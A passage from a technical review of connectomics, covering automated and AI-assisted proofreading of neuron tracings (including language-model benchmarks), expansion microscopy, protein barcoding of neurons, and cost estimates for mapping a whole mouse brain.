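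The team left the positive examples alone because errors in them do more harm. If a synthetic neurite with a detached piece is used as a positive example, SHAPE learns to accept a broken shape. A false join with the same defect is still implausible, so it remains a valid negative example.

Larger shares of synthetic data lowered SHAPE's F1 score. This score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of accepted shapes that are plausible and R is the share of plausible shapes that are accepted.

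| Synthetic share of negative examples | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.91% |
| 5% | 94.10% |
| 10% | 94.64% |
| 50% | 93.65% |
| 90% | 93.43% |
| 100% | 66.70% |

Rieger and colleagues suggest that the real examples contain information that MoGen doesn't reproduce. The result at 100 percent probably has another cause as well. In that training run, every negative example was synthetic and every positive one was real, so SHAPE could have learned to recognise MoGen's artefacts instead of false joins. It would then have accepted every real shape in the test. A classifier that accepts everything gets an F1 score of 66.7 percent when half the test shapes are plausible, almost exactly SHAPE's score. A small share of real false joins among the negative examples prevents this shortcut.

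The 4.4 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. Searching the whole volume takes a lot of computation, so the team did it with only one classifier for each condition, the median of three training runs, and gave no margin of error. They reported error rates at the thresholds that gave the fewest total errors, counting merges and splits equally even though merges take longer to repair. It is unclear how much of the test used axons that were not used for training. Rieger and colleagues describe the reconstruction as covering all axons in the volume, which would include the training axons, while Januszewski and Rieger refer to reserved axons.

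### Answering the fly proofreaders' questions

Janelia's Autoproof learns from decisions people made during focused proofreading of the male fly. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on another 20,000. Its input is a cube of tissue about a micrometre wide, with the two fragments marked. The full version also uses the shape of the fragments over a wider area, nearby synapses and the neurons both fragments connect to. These additions improved accuracy slightly.

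The system's best-known result is that it could deliver 90 percent of the value of this workflow at 20 percent of the cost. Huang and colleagues calculated this from accuracy and did not time anyone. About 4,000 of the 20,000 test pairs were real joins. The program could find 90 percent of them, or 3,600, in a list where at least 90 percent of the entries were right. The list therefore had about 4,000 pairs, a fifth of the total, and people would still check each one. The calculation assumes that every question takes equally long. (The paper's conclusion describes the saving as a 20 percent reduction in time, but the calculation gives 80 percent.)

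The saving applies only to this stage, and doesn't shorten the separation of merged neurons or the linking of orphan fragments.

For orphans, Huang and colleagues accepted joins without checking each one. They took about a million unexamined fragments with 10 to 100 synaptic connections and scored each against every proofread neuron it touched. Two proofreaders reviewed a random sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the team chose a threshold at which one of the proofreaders would have rejected fewer than 3 percent. Autoproof then attached 200,000 fragments. These carried 309,000 sending sites and 2.4 million receiving sites, and attaching them raised the map's connection completeness by 1.3 percentage points.

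At a 3 percent error rate, up to 6,000 of those joins would be wrong, and nobody knows which ones. The two proofreaders also disagreed about some joins and could not judge others from the images. But Autoproof did this work on a real map that other researchers use, which is stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

### Language models as proofreaders

General AI models might answer the same questions without special training. *ConnectomeBench* tested several in 2025 on places in the mouse visual cortex and the female fly brain where people had corrected the tracing. The models saw three views of a neuron's surface but not the microscope images. Each test used a random sample of about 100 cases.

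OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model at judging whether two fragments belonged together, with 75 percent correct in the fly and 79 percent in the mouse. Trained people got 84 and 90 percent. The team achieved o4-mini's scores by reading its explanations, finding wrong assumptions in them and adding rules to the prompt. For example, o4-mini had treated a large gap as proof that two fragments were separate, when a gap can also mean that sections are missing.

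The models were poor at detecting merges. o4-mini got 62 to 63 percent right, compared with 74 to 80 percent for people and 77 to 80 percent for a small image network trained on the task. Even people had trouble when they had only surface views.

The team then built a much larger dataset for *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), with 716,485 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly, and more than 4.5 million images. A single network trained on both the surface views and the microscope images matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges.

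*ConnectomeBench2* describes its decisions as expert-labelled, but many of the examples don't come directly from an expert's edit. According to the dataset card, an earlier release had 401,170 examples, of which about 224,000 were human edits. Software generated the rest as comparison cases, for example by choosing a fragment next to the correct one. The card also describes an image that can reveal the answer, because software chose its viewing angle using the pieces as they were after the correction. A team testing merge detection has to leave that image out.

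*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on this dataset in September. It reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | Preparation | Split errors | Merge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 63–67% | 57–68% |
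| Claude Opus 5 | None | 65–73% | 57–67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four examples in the prompt | 74% | 66–68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Four examples in the prompt | 66–76% | 62–68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Extra training on the full dataset | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| Brown and colleagues' network, microscope images only | Trained on the full dataset | 94.2% | 91.1% |

The ranges cover mouse and fly. The last two rows cover all four species and a larger test set, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. On the smaller mouse and fly test, the best open model, trained on 3,000 sites per species and task, still reached 93 percent on mouse splits and 85 percent on mouse merges. Specialised training matters more than general ability for these tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that a small specialised network is about as good on familiar tissue and costs less per image.

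These tests also limited each model to a fixed set of images and a one-word answer. A proofreader can rotate the neuron, scroll through sections and compare possible continuations. An agent that could do the same might do considerably better, but it would have to decide where to look.

### Cutting merged neurons apart

A program that repairs a merge has to find it and then divide the object correctly. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that does both using rules about anatomy. The software turns each neuron's surface mesh into a graph of branches, labelled with properties such as width, and looks for combinations of properties that real neurons rarely have. A researcher can see which rule led to a cut, whereas it is harder to see why a neural network made one.

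NEURD can only check objects that contain a cell body, so it can't be used on most loose axon fragments. When *ConnectomeBench* tried it on a merge test, only 14 cases qualified, and NEURD identified none of the errors in them, though this was a small trial by another team.

*ContactCut* (Ko, Jeong and Wang, November 2026) examined the cutting step separately. A person or another program supplies the approximate location of the merge, and the software lists the contacts between the object's supervoxels within 500 nanometres of it. For each contact, the software assigns the two supervoxels to different neurons and finds the cut with the smallest total contact area that separates them. If both supervoxels belong to the same axon, this cut goes through the axon. The software therefore compares the resulting cuts and prefers those that go through little contact area and don't just trim off a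 tiny piece.

Ko and colleagues scored each result by its overlap with the human proofreaders' version. For each of the two neurons, they divided the volume shared by the automatic and human versions by the volume covered by either, then averaged the two ratios, so a perfect cut scores 1.

| Method, mouse visual cortex | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Leave the object uncut | 0.358 |
| Cutting method from *ConnectomeBench2* | 0.391 |
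| Cut along a random plane at the error | 0.546 |
| ContactCut | 0.657 |
| Best result among ContactCut's single-contact candidates | 0.843 |

Brown and colleagues' network could identify merges as well as people do, but its cutting method did worse than cutting along a random plane, partly because failed outputs counted as zero. In the fly, Ko and colleagues had to adapt the cutting method because some data weren't public. The adapted method came close to ContactCut on the cases that every method could process.

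ContactCut put 10 percent or less of the object's volume on the wrong side of the cut in only 42 percent of the mouse cases that every method could process. It usually had a much better cut among its candidates but didn't choose it. In a version that offers six alternatives, the best one has an average overlap of 0.826, so for now the method may be most useful for giving a proofreader a few cuts to choose from.

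### Assisting a person

*Probe-EM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is also designed to work with a proofreader, who picks a starting fragment. The program looks for other fragments within 500 nanometres of its loose ends. To check a join across sections, an image model called NeuroSAM 2 treats the sections as frames of a video and follows the outline from one to the next. A join within a section has to pass a test based on several randomly placed points, for example four times out of five. The program adds the accepted fragment and continues from the new ends.

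The team calls the method training-free because NeuroSAM 2 was given no examples of correct and incorrect joins, although it had been trained on labelled images of neurons.

In a user study, three annotators each proofread five neurons from the mouse suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region that controls daily rhythms. With the program, average time fell from 38.1 to 24.6 minutes, and accuracy rose slightly. The reported saving of 33.4 percent is the average of the three annotators' savings, which were 45, 37 and 19 percent. With so few people, one different annotator could change that average considerably. Jiang and colleagues don't give the order in which the annotators worked with and without the program. If the annotators saw the same neurons twice, some of the gain could be due to practice.

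Probe-EM is not accurate enough to run without human review. When it traced bundles of axons on its own, it recovered 75 percent of the missing length, but 37 percent of what it added was wrong. An older supervised network recovered 54 percent, and only 10 percent of what it added was wrong. The older network is probably the better choice for attaching fragments without checking them.

### Single decisions and whole workflows

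| System | What the test covered | Result | Human work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATHFINDER | Joining all axons in a volume | About a tenth of the previous errors | Find and fix the remaining errors |
| Autoproof, ranked questions | One stage of proofreading | 90% of joins in 20% of questions | Check each proposed join |
| Autoproof, orphans | Attaching fragments in a finished map | 200,000 joins, under 3% expected to be wrong | Check a sample |
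| ConnectomeBench2 network | Single decisions at chosen places | Human-level accuracy | Find the places and make the cuts |
| ContactCut | Cutting at a known merge | 42% of mouse cuts nearly right | Find the merge and check the cut |
| Probe-EM | Proofreading neurons with a person | 33.4% less time | Review the additions |

None of these results counts all the human work needed to get from raw segmentation to a map that a team has accepted as finished. PATHFINDER automates more of the tracing than the others, and only Probe-EM's published result comes from timing people.

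A program that makes single decisions accurately can still produce poorly traced neurons, because mistakes add up along an axon. Its accuracy on a balanced test, where half the cases are errors, can also mislead, because nearly every junction in a well-traced map is correct. Suppose one junction in 100 is a false merge, and the program classifies both good and bad junctions correctly 91 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 junctions, it would flag 91 of the 100 merges and 891 good ones. A proofreader could check those 982 places instead of all 10,000. But if the program made the cuts itself, it would break almost ten real neurites for each merge it repaired.

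### Other tissue and other microscopes

PATHFINDER's published error rates come from one volume, one brain region and one kind of microscope. Januszewski and Rieger have trained MoGen on zebra finch and fly neurons, but the error reduction they report is for mouse. Huang and colleagues tested Autoproof on one fly and list transfer to related datasets as future work.

The best evidence on transfer comes from Li and colleagues, who trained models on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. The best adapted language model scored 83 percent on human splits, about ten points lower than on mouse. On human merges, the specialised ConvNeXt network scored 67 percent, down from 86 percent on mouse, while Gemma 4 12B fell from 83 to 77 percent. Gemma scored 83 percent on zebrafish merges, higher than on the fly merges it had trained on. The benchmark's main test set contains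 only 60 human and 54 zebrafish merge cases, so if the transfer test used those, one or two cases would change the scores by a few points.

The human images also came from a different laboratory and a different kind of microscope than the mouse and fly images, so we can't tell whether species, staining or imaging caused the drop in accuracy. A clearer test would use neighbouring pieces of one brain and change one thing at a time.

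Programs that use shape instead of image brightness should be less sensitive to differences between microscopes. ContactCut, which uses no image data, scored almost the same on fly data whether the team had fitted it to mouse corrections (0.6405) or fly corrections (0.6414). SHAPE might share some of this advantage. But shape differs between cell types and brain regions, and PATHFINDER still depends on the quality of the first segmentation, so a volume with many missing sections would probably be a harder test than the published one.

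A laboratory with new tissue will probably need to proofread some of it by hand before using any of these systems. Brown and colleagues found signs that prior training on connectome data and letting the program choose which examples people label could greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed.

### Errors that nobody notices

When people correct every neuron, they find some of the software's mistakes by accident. An automatic system needs deliberate checks, because a wrong join can produce a neuron that looks normal.

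Random audits are the most direct way to check automatic joins. If experts examine 1,000 joins and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3 percent. That would still allow up to three million errors across a billion joins. An audit should therefore examine more of the joins that carry many synapses, where a mistake does the most damage.

The program's confidence can help a tracing team choose which decisions people check. Brown and colleagues report that their network is well calibrated on familiar data, meaning about 90 percent of the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence are right. Calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data, but they could predict where by measuring how much the new examples differed from the training set. A tracing team could have people check both uncertain and unfamiliar cases.

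Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose a program finds 80 merges in a region and a proofreader working separately finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The proofreader found 48 of the program's 80, or 60 percent. If the proofreader also found 60 percent of all the merges in the region, there are about 100 in total, and eight are on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, because the program and the proofreader are likely to miss some of the same merges where membranes are faint.

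Software can check for some of the anatomical signs that proofreaders look for, such as two cell bodies in one object. Huang and colleagues also tried to find merges by looking for neurons that seemed to release more than one transmitter, but the transmitter predictions weren't accurate enough.

Checks against normal anatomy can also hide real differences. Rieger and colleagues mention that brains contain hybrids of axons and dendrites, which a classifier trained on ordinary axons might reject. Autoproof's full version favours joins between fragments with similar synaptic partners, which could make unusual wiring look more typical than it is. Autoproof's team used only the image network for the 200,000 automatic joins, so those joins avoid this bias. Unusual connections may be among those that matter for emulating a particular animal.

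Human ground truth also has gaps. The benchmarks come from records of past edits, so they can include an error that no proofreader noticed as a correct example, and a program that found it would be scored as wrong. Ko and colleagues therefore describe their scores as agreement with past corrections, not as proof of each neuron's true identity. Proofreaders and programs also rely on the same images. Where a section is missing or a membrane didn't stain, independent evidence would have to come from the tissue itself, such as a label that differs between neighbouring neurons.

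## Labelling neurons so that they are easier to trace

Where a membrane is faint or a section is missing, several fragments may look like equally plausible continuations of an axon. Better software can't recover information that the images lack, but researchers can add information before imaging by making neighbouring neurons differ in the proteins they contain. A light microscope can distinguish these protein labels by colour, but it blurs thin axons together, so researchers have to swell the tissue first.

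### How expansion microscopy works

Expansion microscopy enlarges the sample instead of improving the microscope. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), developed at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria with Google, is a version sharp enough to trace every neurite in a block. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes these steps:

1. Anchor the proteins. The team pumps a fixative containing acrylamide through the mouse's heart, cuts the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick and soaks them in epoxides. These chemicals give the proteins small attachments that can bond to a gel.
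2. Form the gel. A solution of acrylamide and sodium acrylate soaks into the slice and sets at 37 °C, forming a mesh that runs through the tissue and holds the proteins.
3. Loosen the tissue. Detergent at 95 °C breaks the links that would stop the tissue from stretching.
4. Swell it. In pure water, negative charges along the mesh repel one another, and the gel grows about fourfold in every direction. Proteins that were 50 nanometres apart are now about 200 nanometres apart.
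5. Swell it again. A second gel, which doesn't swell, keeps the first from shrinking. A third gel then expands the sample to about 16 times its original width.
6. Stain it. A fluorescent dye binds to nearly all proteins, so the cells appear bright and the narrow spaces between them stay dark.

The effective resolution is the microscope's resolution divided by the expansion factor. The microscope used in LICONN resolves about 280 nanometres across the image and 730 along the line of sight. At 16-fold expansion, that is about 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. The finest axons, 100 nanometres thick in life, swell to about 1.5 micrometres.

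The measured expansion factor was 15.44, with a standard deviation of 1.68 across four samples. An error of one standard deviation changes length estimates by about 11 percent and volume estimates by about a third. This has little effect on tracing which neurons connect, but it does affect estimates of a synapse's strength based on its size.

Volume grows with the cube of the width, so a whole mouse brain expanded this much would fill about 1.8 litres. The team's lens can focus only 0.6 millimetres into the gel, or about 39 micrometres of original tissue. To go deeper, the team images the top of the gel, slices off most of the imaged layer and images again. Part of the imaged layer remains after each cut, so consecutive sets of images overlap and leave no gap. Twelve rounds covered a depth of 205 micrometres.

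### How accurately people and software can trace LICONN images

The team's main cortical volume measured 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres, about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Imaging it took 6.5 hours at an average of 17 million voxels per second. At that rate, one microscope would need about nine months to image a cubic millimetre, roughly half as long as one of the Allen Institute's 2020 electron microscopes would take.

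To test human tracing, the team used mice in which a few neurons produce green fluorescent protein. Two annotators, who could see only the general protein stain, traced 37 stretches of axon totalling 880 micrometres. The green signal then showed the true paths. The annotators' agreed tracings contained one error, or 1.1 per millimetre, but one error is far too few for a reliable rate. They also found 259 of 289 dendritic spines.

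The team tested its flood-filling network on 99 hand-traced neurites in a block of hippocampus. The first segmentation had 413 splits and no merges. Automatic joining reduced the splits to 31 and still merged no axons or dendrites, although it attached some spines wrongly. People then proofread the entire block, which contained 18,268 axons with a total length of 342 millimetres.

That is an average of only 19 micrometres per axon, because the block was 14 micrometres thick. The result shows that software can trace densely packed neurites in these images, but few of the axons were long enough to accumulate errors. The training examples also came from the same block, so new tissue might be harder to trace.

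The team describes the automatic accuracy as comparable to the best results from electron microscopy, but did not image the same tissue with both methods. It found that quantities such as spine density agreed with published electron microscopy data, but such averages can match even when many individual connections are wrong.

### The molecules that LICONN labelled

Antibodies carrying coloured dyes can mark specific proteins in the same sample, which electron microscopy can't do directly. They reach their targets more easily if they are applied after the first expansion. The remaining expansion makes an antibody about 10 nanometres long equivalent to less than 1 nanometre in the original tissue.

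The LICONN team labelled bassoon on the sending side of synapses, and SHANK2 and PSD95 on the receiving side of excitatory ones. Gephyrin marked inhibitory synapses. Other antibodies labelled calcium channels, glutamate receptors and a marker of one type of inhibitory neuron. A modeller needs this information to work out what each synapse does. On one dendrite, the labels identified 501 excitatory synapses and 80 inhibitory ones.

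The team imaged at most two of these proteins at a time alongside the general stain. To get around this limit, they trained a network to predict bassoon and SHANK2 from the general stain alone. Its predictions identified complete excitatory synapses with an F1 score of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 from antibodies in a separate test. The team still had to label inhibitory synapses because their structure is less distinctive.

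LICONN also showed gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are missing from most connectomes. The protein it labelled, connexin-43, joins astrocytes, a type of supporting cell. Mapping electrical connections between neurons would need a different antibody.

### Giving each neuron a protein barcode

Expansion makes neurites easier to see, but all neurons still look alike. In 2007, a Harvard team gave neurons random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, which produced about 90 distinguishable colours. According to *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy*, blurring mixes the colours of neighbouring neurites, so colour alone could separate only a small share of the neurons in a circuit.

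E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, combines expansion with a much larger set of labels in a method called PRISM. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, describe a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. They made 18 versions of green fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag that a matching antibody binds to. They put the gene for each version into a separate harmless virus, injected a mixture of all 18 viruses into a living mouse and waited at least three weeks.

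Each infected neuron took up a random selection of viruses and made the protein tags they encoded, which spread through its cell body, dendrites and axon. The team then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained a few tags at a time. After imaging each set, they removed the antibodies with hot detergent before applying the next. Reading all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins took 12 rounds of imaging. Each staining cycle needed two overnight soaks, one in antibodies that recognise the tags and one in antibodies that carry the dyes.

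Suppose an axon fragment contains tags 2, 5, 11 and 14 and ends at a damaged spot. Four fragments begin on the other side, and only one contains the same four tags. The software can join the matching fragments without an image of the tissue between them.

The software compares the brightness of tags as well as their presence or absence. In 74 neurons, a tag's brightness in the cell body predicted its brightness at the far end of the longest traced branch well (R² = 0.82), so the software can distinguish two neurons that have the same tags in different proportions.

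### How many labels are enough

With n labels, each present or absent, there are at most 2ⁿ combinations. Eighteen labels give 262,144, or 262,143 without the one with no labels present. Two neurons can still get the same combination by chance, and this is more likely when some combinations are more common than others.

If each label appears independently in a share p of neurons, two neurons match on one label with probability p² + (1 − p)², since both must have it or both must lack it. The probability that they match on all n labels is

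q = [p² + (1 − p)²]ⁿ.

With 18 labels and a one-half chance (p) that a neuron carries any given label, the chance (q) that two neurons carry the same combination is one in 262,144. In the pilot, each label appeared in only 22 percent of labelled neurons on average. At that rate, the formula gives a q of about one in 1,900, because most neurons lack most labels and therefore resemble one another.

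The pilot did worse than that. Of 146 labelled cell bodies, 120 had a unique combination and the other 26 shared 11 combinations. That makes 20 matching pairs out of a possible 10,585, or about one in 530. This is probably because labels don't arrive independently, since some neurons take up many viruses and others only one or two. Of the 26 cells that shared a combination, 18 had only a single label.

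E11's figure of 100,000 is the number of different barcodes expected in a simulated injection that labels a million cells, so on average ten cells would share each barcode. The same simulations predict that in a population of about 5,000 cells, half would have a unique barcode, and in a population of about 420, three-quarters would.

A barcode only has to be unique among the fragments that the software might confuse. Intact tissue may have only a few loose ends nearby, but a missing section cuts every neurite that crosses it. At the density of the LICONN hippocampus block, roughly 1,300 axons pass within 10 micrometres of any point. The table uses the formula to show how many labels would keep the risk of any false match below 1 percent.

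| Wrong candidates to rule out | Labels needed if each is in 50% of neurons | Labels needed if each is in 22% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 14 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 28 |
| 70 million (a whole mouse brain) | 33 | 54 |

Eighteen labels are therefore about enough for ten candidates at the pilot's average expression, and would be enough for 1,000 if each label appeared in half the neurons. Park and colleagues suggest that 30 labels could uniquely barcode every cell in a mouse brain. If each label appeared in half the neurons, about 94 percent of the brain's neurons would have a unique combination. At the pilot's average of 22 percent, the average neuron would share its combination with more than 200 others, though most of them would be too far away to be confused with it.

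Reading errors raise the requirement further. If the microscope and software misread each label 2 percent of the time, they read all 18 correctly in only 70 percent of fragments. Allowing one label to mismatch would recover most of the rest, but it would accept neurons whose true barcodes differ by one label. At 22 percent expression, the chance of a false match would rise from one in 1,900 to about one in 190. Using brightness avoids some of this loss. In simulated gaps, Park and colleagues matched fragments more accurately with raw brightness than with labels reduced to present or absent.

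### What the hippocampus pilot achieved

The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, with voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres. The viruses had labelled 49 percent of the 298 cell bodies in that volume.

The software used the barcodes in two stages. For each pair of voxels, it first multiplied the usual shape-based affinity by the similarity of their barcodes, so it joined them only when both were high. This prevented merges but caused extra splits. The software then averaged the barcode over each fragment and joined fragments with similar averages whose ends were within about 10 micrometres. It also compared fragments up to about 30 micrometres apart, and counted clearly different barcodes as evidence against a join. Without this longer-range comparison, a series of small mistakes could have linked two quite different neurons.

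Park and colleagues scored the first stage by normalised expected run length, which is the expected run length as a share of the longest possible. Tracing from a single green channel scored 0.046. Adding barcodes raised the score to 0.18 and reduced the number of edits needed to correct the result from 1,466 to 690. On a smaller region, the second stage raised the run-length score from 0.446 to 0.610.

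*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined eightfold gain. The two run-length gains above multiply to only about 5.4, so the eightfold figure probably comes from other measurements. Both figures compare PRISM with a single-colour light microscope image of the same labelled neurons. The pilot didn't compare PRISM with electron microscopy or with a system such as PATHFINDER.

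The second stage also introduced merges, raising the merge part of the error score from 0.010 to 0.029, while the split part fell from 0.144 to 0.057. The total score still improved, but it gives merges no extra weight. The test followed the main paths of neurites and left out small spines. Outside the central region that the team chose for testing, there were more stitching and alignment faults, and accuracy was substantially lower.

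During segmentation, the team used barcodes to reconnect neurites across small gaps where the signal had faded. The evidence for crossing hundreds of micrometres is weaker, because the team simulated those gaps by ignoring the tissue between two blocks and assumed perfect tracing within each block. Matching got worse as the gap widened and as the number of candidate neurites grew. A fully labelled brain would have many more candidates than the pilot did, so covering more neurons without adding labels would make matching harder.

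### Reading barcodes as genetic sequences

RNA barcodes can be far more diverse. *Applications of Nanotechnology for Spatial Omics* notes that a 30-letter sequence allows about 10¹⁸ combinations (4³⁰), enough that all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would almost certainly have different barcodes.

In MAPseq, a virus gives each neuron a random RNA sequence, or barcode, and a protein carries copies of it along the axon. Researchers cut out brain regions and sequence the RNA in each to see where each neuron's barcode turns up. BARseq adds sequencing directly in the tissue, which shows where the cell bodies are. These methods can find the destinations of thousands of neurons at once, but RNA doesn't fill a cell evenly enough to show the path of its axon. Finding a barcode in a region also doesn't show which neurons the axon connects to there.

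SYNseq was an attempt to read connections from sequences. It placed a barcode on each side of a synapse and joined the two chemically, so that each joined pair would record a connection. According to the abstract quoted in diyhpl.us' *MAPseq and BARseq*, the joining step was too inefficient for widespread use.

Some genetic labels are also visible under electron microscopes. *Genetically encoded barcodes for correlative volume electron microscopy* (2023) describes protein shells that contain metal-binding parts and that software could sort into six classes. These might mark cell types, but telling individual neurons apart would require combining them into many more patterns.

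### Comparison with electron microscopy

| | Electron microscopy | LICONN | PRISM pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fineness of the images | Pixels of about 4 nm, sections of 30–50 nm in the largest samples | Resolution of about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth | Voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm |
| Neurons visible | All, where the stain and sections are intact | All, through a general protein stain | About half the cell bodies, and the axons of infected cells |
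| Imaging rounds | One | One, with up to three colours | 12 |
| Genetic modification | None | None | Viruses injected into the living animal |
| Largest volume | About 1 mm³ | About 0.001 mm³ | About 0.01 mm³ |

PRISM alone can't produce a connectome, because neurons without barcodes are missing from its images. E11 plans to add a general stain like LICONN's, which would show every neurite, and to use barcodes where it's unclear whether two fragments belong to the same neuron. The combined method would need both LICONN's finer resolution and PRISM's repeated staining, and neither method has a published volume larger than a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

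Light microscopes have imaged far more tissue than any electron microscope dataset covers, but at lower resolution. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes a mouse olfactory bulb that a team expanded twofold and imaged in ten days. The imaged tissue had a volume of about 32 cubic millimetres before expansion. Voxels of 28 × 28 × 67.5 nanometres were small enough to reconstruct axons but too large to capture every dendrite and synapse. The review assumes that 4.5-fold expansion, with voxels of about 12 × 12 × 30 nanometres, would be enough for a full connectome.

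Viruses have to deliver the barcodes while the animal is alive, so barcodes can't help with a brain that is already preserved. LICONN's general stain works on animals that haven't been genetically modified, but its published protocol starts with a special fixative at death.

The financial case for barcodes comes mainly from their developer, E11. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, E11's Andrew Payne wrote in 2024 that proofreading made up more than 95 percent of the projected cost of a mouse connectome, and predicted at least a hundredfold saving. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* gives E11's target as $100 million but adds that nobody yet knows how much labour barcodes will save. The pilot measured how many edits its segmentation needed, but not how long people took to make them. PATHFINDER has since lowered the estimate of proofreading work without changing the tissue,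 so there is less labour for barcodes to save. Their more distinctive advantage may be in tracing neurons across damaged tissue and checking joins that shape-based software would accept.

Payne planned to increase both barcode diversity and imaged volume about tenfold a year and map a whole mouse brain within five years. Ten months later, E11's full release of the method still used the hippocampus pilot as its main dataset. Tenfold annual growth from that pilot's volume would require imaging about one cubic millimetre by December 2026.

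## What a whole mouse connectome would cost

The value of barcodes or better tracing software depends on how much human correction would otherwise cost. Estimates of that labour for a whole mouse brain range from 100,000 to a million person-years. Google's researchers estimate that PATHFINDER, their software for joining fragments, would reduce one of these figures by a factor of 84. If they are right, most of the budget would go on microscopes and computers instead of people.

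### The published estimates

In 2014, researchers already expected that electron microscopes could image a whole mouse brain for less than $100 million. Nobody could reliably estimate the total, because the cost of tracing axons through the images depended on how far software would improve and how much of the work volunteers might do.

The most widely quoted figures now come from the Wellcome Trust's 2023 report: $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. *Scaling up connectomics*, the Wellcome web page that presents the report, proposes a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Wellcome expects a handful of centres to do the imaging and the software stages to be spread much more widely. It also recommends mapping many smaller pieces of mouse brain in which researchers have recorded activity or labelled molecules, to make the main map easier to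 interpret. The totals below exclude this work.

Another approach starts from the cost of a single neuron. Thomas Macrina estimated for Zanichelli and colleagues that the local axon of one mouse pyramidal neuron takes 40 hours of outsourced work at $10 an hour, or $400. Multiplying by 70 million neurons gives $28 billion and 1.4 million person-years, both above Wellcome's ranges.

That estimate could be too low or too high. It leaves out the parts of each axon that lie beyond a block of about a cubic millimetre, but it also applies the pyramidal rate to every cell, and many neurons are far smaller. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. If the mouse cerebellum is similarly crowded, the average neuron should take much less than 40 hours. If Macrina's fivefold improvement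 in hippocampus held everywhere, the cost would fall to $5.6 billion.

Imaging estimates also differ. Twenty 91-beam microscopes running continuously for four years would log about 700,000 machine-hours. At the $1,000 to $5,000 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, that would cost $0.7–3.5 billion, well above Wellcome's figure. But a microscope that they price at $10 million, with another $10 million of maintenance over four years, would cost about $570 an hour if it ran continuously. Their hourly range probably includes staff and idle time, or reflects the prices that facilities charge outside users.

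*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* prices a multi-beam microscope at $4 million. Twenty of them would cost $80 million to buy and perhaps another $80 million to maintain, which leaves $40–140 million of Wellcome's imaging budget for staff and everything else. A project could plausibly stay within that budget if it owned its machines and kept them busy, but not if it rented time by the hour.

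### How many person-years Wellcome's figure represents

Published versions of Wellcome's labour estimate differ by up to a factor of ten. Wellcome's web page gives about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Rieger and colleagues start from 300,000, which they describe as the report's lower estimate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives 300,000 to a million and puts proofreading at over 97 percent of the budget.

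A budget of $7–21 billion is consistent with either labor estimate. Spread over 300,000 to a million person-years, it would pay $21,000 to $23,000 a year, or about $11 an hour, which is close to the outsourced rate that Macrina used. At $70,000 a year, it would pay for exactly 100,000 to 300,000 person-years. The larger range could therefore describe outsourced work and the smaller one better-paid staff, though the two ranges would then also imply different speeds of work.

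Scaling up from the fly brain gives a rough independent check. Proofreading the female fly's brain took 33 person-years, and the estimate for a mouse depends on which measure of size is used. Payne puts the mouse brain at about 6,500 times the size of the fly's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the materials that Zanichelli and colleagues published, gives 10,000 times the volume. Multiplying 33 by each ratio gives the last column of this table.

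| Basis for scaling | Mouse brain relative to fly brain | Person-years, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 500 times | 16,500 |
| Volume | 6,500–10,000 times | 215,000–330,000 |
| Length of neurites | 17,000 times | 560,000 |

Length is the best guide of the three, and it supports the larger version of Wellcome's estimate, at least for software like that used for the fly map. That map also left many small twigs unattached, and thin mouse axons are harder to trace per millimetre, so the true figure for 2023 methods could be even higher.

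Forecasts of this kind have been far too high before. Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis, all of whom later worked on the Wellcome report, estimated that an adult fly brain would take 500 to 5,000 person-years of manual labour. The actual figure was 15 to 150 times lower. Their estimate was for manual work, and they expected automatic segmentation to speed it up, which it did. Wellcome's figure is also based on the methods of its day. An 84-fold saving would be large, but it is within the range by which the fly estimate was too high.

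### Where the 157 person-years come from

Rieger and colleagues calculate that MoGen would save 157 person-years. They divide 300,000 person-years by 84 to get the about 3,570 that remain after PATHFINDER, then take 4.4 percent of that because MoGen's synthetic neurites removed 4.4 percent of the remaining errors.

The calculation assumes that labour falls in proportion to the number of errors, which would be true if every error took equally long to find and fix. Merges take longer to repair than splits, so the saving would be larger than 4.4 percent if most of the errors that MoGen removed were merges. The saving could be much smaller if proofreaders spend most of their time searching for errors, because they would still have to search nearly as much tissue.

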